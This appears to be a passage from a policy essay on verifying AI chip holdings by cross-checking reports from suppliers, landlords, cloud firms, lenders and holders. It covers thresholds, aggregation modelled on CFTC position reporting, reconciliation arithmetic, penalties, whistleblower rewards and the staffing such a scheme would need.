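Some silicon and memory will be spoiled or still in stock, so small differences between the first three rows are normal. The 170,000 finished chips that the designer left out are much harder to explain.

The packager's count is the most useful because it covers finished chips. The memory suppliers' count is a good check on it, particularly because TSMC often both fabricates and packages the chips. If TSMC understated both figures for an important customer, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron would still have a record of the memory. To use that record, an authority would need to know which chip design the memory was for, and the suppliers might resist disclosing this because it would reveal a customer's production plans.

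None of these companies knows where Google installs the chips. Utilities could report the power that each site uses, and customers such as Anthropic could report the TPUs they rent, but no outside customer could report the chips that Google uses for its own models. Google's financial auditor might help. Auditors tend to worry more about assets that a company claims but doesn't have than about the undeclared assets that matter for a chip register. But a company that left a data centre off the register would probably keep it in its accounts for tax reasons, and the auditor could compare the two lists.

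The company pays its auditor, which weakens this check, but an auditor can resign. Supermicro's auditor, EY, resigned during an audit in 2024. The company's later review found no evidence of fraud, and the resignation didn't prove that anyone was smuggling chips. An authority could still reasonably treat such a resignation as a reason to inspect.

Google now has no obvious reason to hide TPUs, because US law doesn't limit how many an American company can own at home. A treaty limit would give it one, and would also make it important to verify Huawei's chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. If the designer, foundry, packager and buyer were all in one country, its government could make them file matching false reports, so other countries would need inspections or evidence from suppliers elsewhere.

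### Warnings that nobody acts on

More reports would have done little to shorten the last stage of the Megaspeed case. By the end of June 2025, Commerce had asked for the sales records and inspected the company, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Commerce took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury had wanted the company listed for months. The joint statement gave no reason for the delay. Commerce acted only after public criticism from lawmakers and other officials.

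Private companies sometimes acted before the government did. Megaspeed's landlord, Bridge Data Centres, removed it as a tenant seven months before the government listed it. Tom's Hardware reports that the landlord was trying to raise about $6 billion and enlarge a loan at the time, so it had good reason to drop a notorious customer. But a tenant that leaves can take its servers with it, and the authority may lose track of the chips unless the landlord has to report the departure and the new address.

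## A reporting design that exposes missing holdings

The cheapest reports are the ones a firm can fill in from records it already keeps. No country collects all of them yet, but a government could combine duties and contracts that already exist into a scheme like this:

| Who reports | What they report | How often | Smallest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers and resellers | Buyer, its ultimate parent, address, date and chip identifiers | Monthly | One server |
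| Landlords | Tenant and contracted power | Quarterly | About 110 kilowatts |
| Cloud companies | Customer, its ultimate parent and chips rented | Quarterly | About 76 H100s |
| Lenders and lessors | Borrower or lessee, and the chips in the contract | Quarterly | One server |
| Holders | Every chip in the corporate group, by model and site | Quarterly | About 760 H100s |

The authority would check each holder's declaration against the other reports. All the quarterly reports would use the same cut-off date, and the authority could demand a count for a past date of its choice.

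### How large a holding to report

Governments have set or proposed thresholds ranging from about 200 H100s to about 100,000, partly because the thresholds measure different things:

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | In H100s | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, advance notice (withdrawn) | 3.2 million TPP | about 200 | One shipment |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts | about 340 | One data centre |
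| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | about 760 | Computing power available to restricted companies |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country quota (withdrawn) | 790 million TPP | about 50,000 | Exports to one country |
| BIS cluster proposal, 2024 (never final) | 10^20 operations per second | 50,500 or 101,000 | One cluster |

The advance notice was a condition of one of the Diffusion Rule's licence exemptions. According to JD Supra, the buyer also had to tell BIS when it reached the exemption's yearly limit, so both parties to the trade would have reported to BIS. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that a country could double its quota by giving the United States certain assurances.

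The right threshold depends on what the reports are for. An authority overseeing only frontier developers could set it at 50,000 H100s and deal with very few firms. For export control, 760 H100s is a sensible starting point because BIS already regulates access to that much computing power. A treaty banning large training runs might also need a low threshold. Scher and Thiergart expect a government that secretly broke such a ban to spread the work over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

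The intermediaries need a lower threshold than the holder, because a company can divide its chips among them. If landlords report every tenant with *L* chips or more, a company that wants to keep *T* chips out of their reports needs at least

*T* ÷ (*L* − 1)

landlords, rounded up. To hide 760 H100s it would need two landlords if *L* were 760, four if *L* were 200 and eleven if *L* were 76, the level in the scheme above. But 76 H100s draw only about 110 kilowatts, and plenty of tenants with no AI chips use that much. Landlords would object to reporting them all, with some justification. If the authority used the EU's 500 kilowatts instead, the lists would be much shorter, but a company could hide 760 H100s in three buildings.

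### Adding up what one owner controls

A company could also split its chips among subsidiaries. Ten subsidiaries with 700 H100s each would all be below the threshold, although their parent had 7,000. The authority therefore has to add up all the chips held under one ultimate parent before it applies the threshold.

US export rules do not yet offer a single test for this. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* describes a separate rule that would extend export restrictions on listed companies to foreign companies they own. The rule adds stakes together, so it would restrict a foreign company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. But it considers only ownership, so a fund that owned 40% of a cloud company and appointed most of its board would not count as its owner. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, to match a trade truce with China.

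Holland & Knight reads the November rule on remote access as covering control as well as ownership. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear under the rule whether an operator that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies should count 500 or 1,000. A register of holdings would treat the companies as two holders, but BIS may want the combined figure.

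US futures markets have a well-developed system for adding up positions. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as corn, at a set price on a later date. The regulator, the CFTC (Commodity Futures Trading Commission), wants to know whether one trader controls a large part of a market, even if that trader uses several brokers. It works like this:

1. Brokers check each customer's position at the end of every day. If a customer reaches the reporting level in any one delivery month, the broker reports the customer's whole position in that commodity, including months in which it is small.
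2. The broker files a form identifying each new account that reaches the level, including who controls it.
3. The CFTC may ask the trader for a more detailed form, which covers links to other accounts through financial interest or control.
4. CFTC staff combine the related accounts and treat them as one trader.

The first rule would suit chips well. Once a customer reached the reporting level at one site, a cloud company would report everything that customer rented from it, so the customer could not hide the rest in small amounts at the company's other sites. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also has a section on "omnibus accounts", which one broker keeps at another for its own customers. Microsoft is in a similar position when it rents chips from a neocloud and then rents them to a customer of its own. The neocloud could mark Microsoft as a reseller, and Microsoft would then report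 its own customer.

The CFTC compares brokers' reports with separate data from the exchanges. In its fictitious example, the exchange's data show that Firm A's customers hold contracts to buy 2,450 lots of corn. If Firm A reported that its large customers alone held 2,600, the CFTC would ask the exchange about the discrepancy. It also makes inquiries when a firm's position is many times the reporting level but the firm reports few or no large traders. A chip authority could make the same two checks, questioning a server maker that reported selling more chips than Nvidia had delivered to it, and a landlord that had a 50-megawatt AI data centre but reported no tenants.

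If a trader uses many brokers and the CFTC thinks its information is incomplete, the CFTC can demand the figures directly from the trader, though it seldom does. Under the rules in the eCFR, the trader must then list open contracts, purchases and sales for each day the CFTC specifies.

The CFTC can tolerate more gaps than a chip authority could. Its reports usually cover 70% to 90% of the open contracts in a market, because it deliberately leaves out small traders. If a chip register missed 10% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025, it would miss 2 million, three times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. This is a good reason for sellers to report every server, even if others report only above a minimum.

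### Matching four reports

Suppose that company A starts the year with no chips and scraps none. At the end of the year, the authority receives these figures, all for the same model of chip:

- A supplier reports selling 10,000 chips to A.
- A reports holding 6,000 and selling 2,000 to company B.
- B reports receiving 1,200 from A.
- A's lender lists 7,000 of A's chips as collateral.

These figures disagree in three places:

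| Comparison | Difference | Possible honest reason | Possible dishonest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's 10,000 against the 8,000 that A accounts for | 2,000 | Chips in transit, returned or at a forgotten site | A is hiding chips or has sold them secretly |
| A's 2,000 sold against B's 1,200 received | 800 | A delivery on the road, or one that B's subsidiary recorded | A invented part of the sale, or B is hiding chips |
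| Lender's 7,000 against A's 6,000 held | 1,000 | An old list, or chips in storage that A did not count | A lied to the authority or to the bank |

The authority should not add the three differences, because they overlap. If A stays responsible for every chip until a buyer confirms receiving it, A should have 10,000 − 1,200 = 8,800. It declares 6,000, so 2,800 are missing. The lender's list may show where 1,000 of those are, which leaves 1,800. But if the list is old and includes chips that A has since sold to B, it may not locate any of them. Between 1,800 and 2,800 chips therefore have no confirmed location. Even the lower figure is more than twice the threshold in the US rule.

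All four reports could still come from honest firms. They could also come from a smuggler and three honest firms:

| Where the chips are | If A is honest | If A is a smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| Running at A's declared sites | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| In crates at A's warehouse, pledged to the lender | 1,000 | |
| Running in a hall A has not declared, pledged to the lender | | 1,000 |
| With B | 1,200 | 1,200 |
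| On the way to B | 800 | |
| On the way from the supplier to A | 1,000 | |
| With a banned buyer | | 1,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Clearer forms would prevent most of the honest disagreements. They should count a chip from the day it arrives, even if it is still in a crate, and have a separate line for chips in transit. The authority could then compare identifiers to find the disputed chips, and ask A to explain the difference before revealing how many chips the authority thinks are missing. The difference will disappear in the next report if the chips were in transit, but not if A smuggled them.

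The size of the difference also helps show whether a late delivery could explain it. A buyer that receives 10,000 chips evenly over a year gets about 830 a month, so a difference of 800 could easily be one late delivery. A difference of 2,000 would be more than two months of deliveries.

The landlords' reports could show whether the 1,000 chips on the lender's list are running in an undeclared hall or sitting in crates, where they would use no power. If they are running, they need about 1.5 megawatts, and some landlord should have reported A or one of its subsidiaries as a tenant.

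A more careful smuggler would declare 8,800 chips, including the 1,800 it no longer had. Every total except the disputed sale to B would then agree, and the authority would have to send an inspector. Checking about 14 of the declared chips at random would give the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

### When two reporters miss the same holding

A second reporter helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose that a supplier and a landlord each miss one holding in ten. If their failures are independent, they both miss

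0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or one holding in a hundred. If they collude, or rely on the same false document, they can miss the same holdings every time, and the second report adds nothing. Both then miss one in ten.

Most real pairs will be somewhere in between. If each reporter misses a share *m* of holdings and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

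With *m* at 10%, a correlation of 0.1 almost doubles the share, from 1% to 1.9%. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

Reporters can make the same error without conspiring. A supplier and a bank may both copy the end user's name from the same forged certificate. A landlord and a cloud company may both leave out a customer because it falls below the same reporting threshold. For each figure, the authority should ask where the reporter got it. A supplier counts the servers it ships, and a landlord reads its own electricity meter, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake about quantity. A lender that forwards the borrower's list without visiting the data centre adds little independent evidence.

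The authority could estimate how many holdings both reporters have missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. For two lists of holders, the estimate of the true total is

holders on first list × holders on second list ÷ holders on both lists

Suppose there are 1,000 holders and each list has 900 of them. If omissions from the two lists are independent, 810 holders should be on both, and the estimated total is 900 × 900 ÷ 810 = 1,000. Together the lists contain 990 different holders, so the authority would correctly conclude that about ten are missing from both.

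Now suppose the correlation is 0.5. About 855 holders are on both lists, and the estimate falls to 947. The lists name 945 holders, so the authority would think it had missed two when it had missed 55. Close agreement between two lists can therefore mean that both miss the same holders. To check, inspectors would need to search some areas without using either list, for example by visiting every large electricity customer in one district.

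### Making it costly to hide chips

Hiding chips, like hiding income, is profitable on average if the probability of detection and proof is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If a cloud company could make $10 million by secretly selling 760 H100s to a banned buyer, and would lose $10 million in fines and legal costs if caught, the probability has to reach 50% to deter the sale. If the company would also lose access to new chips that would have earned it $30 million, a probability of 20% is enough. For a trading company with little to lose, the probability might have to reach 80%.

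**Following up.** The probability of proving a hidden holding depends on the authority as well as the reporters. If one report reveals 90% of hidden holdings and the authority investigates and proves half of those cases, the probability is 45%. A second, independent reporter raises it only to 49.5%. With a single report and an authority that proves 80% of the cases, it would be 72%. Once a government has one good set of reports, it may therefore gain more from hiring investigators than from adding reporters. Both improvements together raise the probability to about 79%, which is still slightly too low to deter the trading company.

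A smuggler can avoid losing future supplies by starting another company. BIS's suspended ownership rule would cover a new foreign subsidiary of a listed company, but not a sister company if their common owner was not listed. The authority would have to apply the penalty to the people who control the smuggling company, which is another reason to require information about control in the reports.

**Penalties on reporters.** A seller that leaves out a sale should lose more than it can expect to gain. If it makes $3,400 on each chip and has a 25% chance of being caught, it has to lose at least $10,200 a chip when caught. BIS has said it may put foreign companies involved in evading the November rule on its Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. But severe penalties for every error would give reporters a reason to conceal their mistakes, so the authority could waive the penalty when a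 firm corrects a report before anyone asks about it.

**Whistleblower rewards.** An employee who knows about hidden chips may provide better evidence than another reporting form. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and say these methods can test many kinds of claims, including claims about how many chips a factory has made.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people to report export violations to BIS. A whistleblower whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The fines would also pay for the programme.

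PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House bill, adds that the fine collected would have to exceed $1 million and that people who are not US citizens could claim. Including non-citizens matters because many likely witnesses work in Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan. Employees could also sue an employer that retaliated against them.

The proposed BIS reward programme is modelled on the SEC's. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* says the SEC programme helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, and expects the BIS version to pay for itself. An insider at a large server maker could receive 10% to 30% of the fine, which would be $2 million to $6 million on a fine of $20 million. But if a smuggling company has already spent or hidden its money, there may be no fine to collect and so no money for a reward.

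Rewards could matter even if they had a modest effect on each person. If they raised each person's yearly chance of talking from 1% to 3%, the chance that at least one of 20 people exposed the hidden chips would rise from 18% to 46%. Nobody has measured this effect for chip smuggling, so the 3% is an illustration.

The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it unanimously, and congress.wiki (2026) dates the Senate's amended text to 20 May 2026. It was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). It was not among the three chip bills that Eastland named in early December as additions to the annual defence bill. The bill would reward only reports of export violations, so Congress would have to extend the reward to cover reports of an American company hiding chips at home from a new register.

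### Counting the chips already sold

The scheme needs an opening inventory, because chips sold before the scheme began would otherwise stay hidden. Every holder would declare the chips it held on the same day, so that nobody could move chips between sites and count them twice.

Landlords would be more useful than suppliers' old invoices because they know who is using power now. The invoices would show who first bought the chips, but many of those buyers will have resold them. The authority could begin with the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, which together have more than three quarters of the world's AI computing power, and use the landlords' lists to look for other holders.

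A company that bought chips legally but kept poor records may not declare them if it expects a fine. BIS already asks companies to report themselves for past rentals that they may have thought were legal, which could make them more cautious about declaring chips. An amnesty for late paperwork would probably improve the inventory. Extending it to smuggling would improve the inventory more, but it would reward the people that export controls are meant to stop, and few governments would agree to it.

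Many smuggled chips would therefore stay off the inventory. It would still make them harder to use openly, because the law could make it an offence to hold an undeclared chip after the deadline. An investigator who found one would no longer have to prove how it got there.

A register could track second-hand sales through the written warning that the November rule requires sellers to give with unlicensed sales. Sellers must also keep a record of the warning, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). If the seller added the chip's identifier to the warning and sent the authority a copy, each resale would update the register.

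A reseller might not bother to report a sale, so the buyer needs a reason to insist on it. The authority could let buyers check whether a chip is registered to the seller and whether a lender has a claim on it. A cautious buyer would want to know both before paying, as someone buying a used car checks for unpaid loans. A buyer in Shenzhen wouldn't care, but the chip would stay registered to the last honest owner, who would have to explain where it went.

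Chips should stay on the register until a recycler reports destroying them. The authority could also compare operators' scrapping rates. If most operators scrap 2% of a model in a year and one claims 12%, an inspector should ask to watch that operator's next round of scrapping. A fire or a faulty batch could explain the difference, and in that case an insurer or the server maker should have a record.

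### Protecting the file

The CFTC gives each reporting firm and trader a confidential number. The law bars it from publishing anyone's positions except in limited circumstances, and it publishes weekly totals instead. A chip authority could also publish totals, but it should do so only when they cover enough companies to hide each one's holding. In a country with two large operators, each could subtract its own chips from the total and learn the other's.

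Random registration numbers could also reduce the damage if someone stole the authority's file. The designer would give each chip a number and keep the list that links it to the chip's serial number. Sellers and holders would report only the registration number. The authority could still see when two companies had declared the same chip, but a smuggler who stole the file could not copy genuine serial numbers from it. The authority would ask the designer for the serial number when it sent an inspector. Landlords and holders could keep exact addresses to themselves until then, although the authority would be slower to spot two companies claiming the same hall.

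### How many people it would take

A rough staffing estimate can start from the 4,000 or so holdings of 760 H100s each that might lie outside Epoch AI's list of known owners. The real number of holdings is probably lower, because some are much larger.

If inspectors visited a tenth of the 4,000 each year, and each visit took two people one week, including travel and writing up, the visits would take 4,000 working days a year. That would require 20 inspectors working 200 days a year each.

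The number of analysts needed depends mainly on the quality of the reports. Holders would file 16,000 declarations a year. If 5% needed a day of an analyst's time, four analysts could do the work. If 56% did, the same share as the FATCA forms that had missing or invalid taxpayer numbers, it would take about 45. Software that rejected forms without a valid company number would probably save more money than any other part of the scheme. Complicated cases would need more than a day, and prosecutions would also need lawyers and investigators.

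The opening inventory would need many more people for a short time. To visit all 4,000 holders once within two years, the authority would need about 100 inspectors. With only 20, the visits would take ten years, and by then operators would probably have scrapped most of the chips on the original list.
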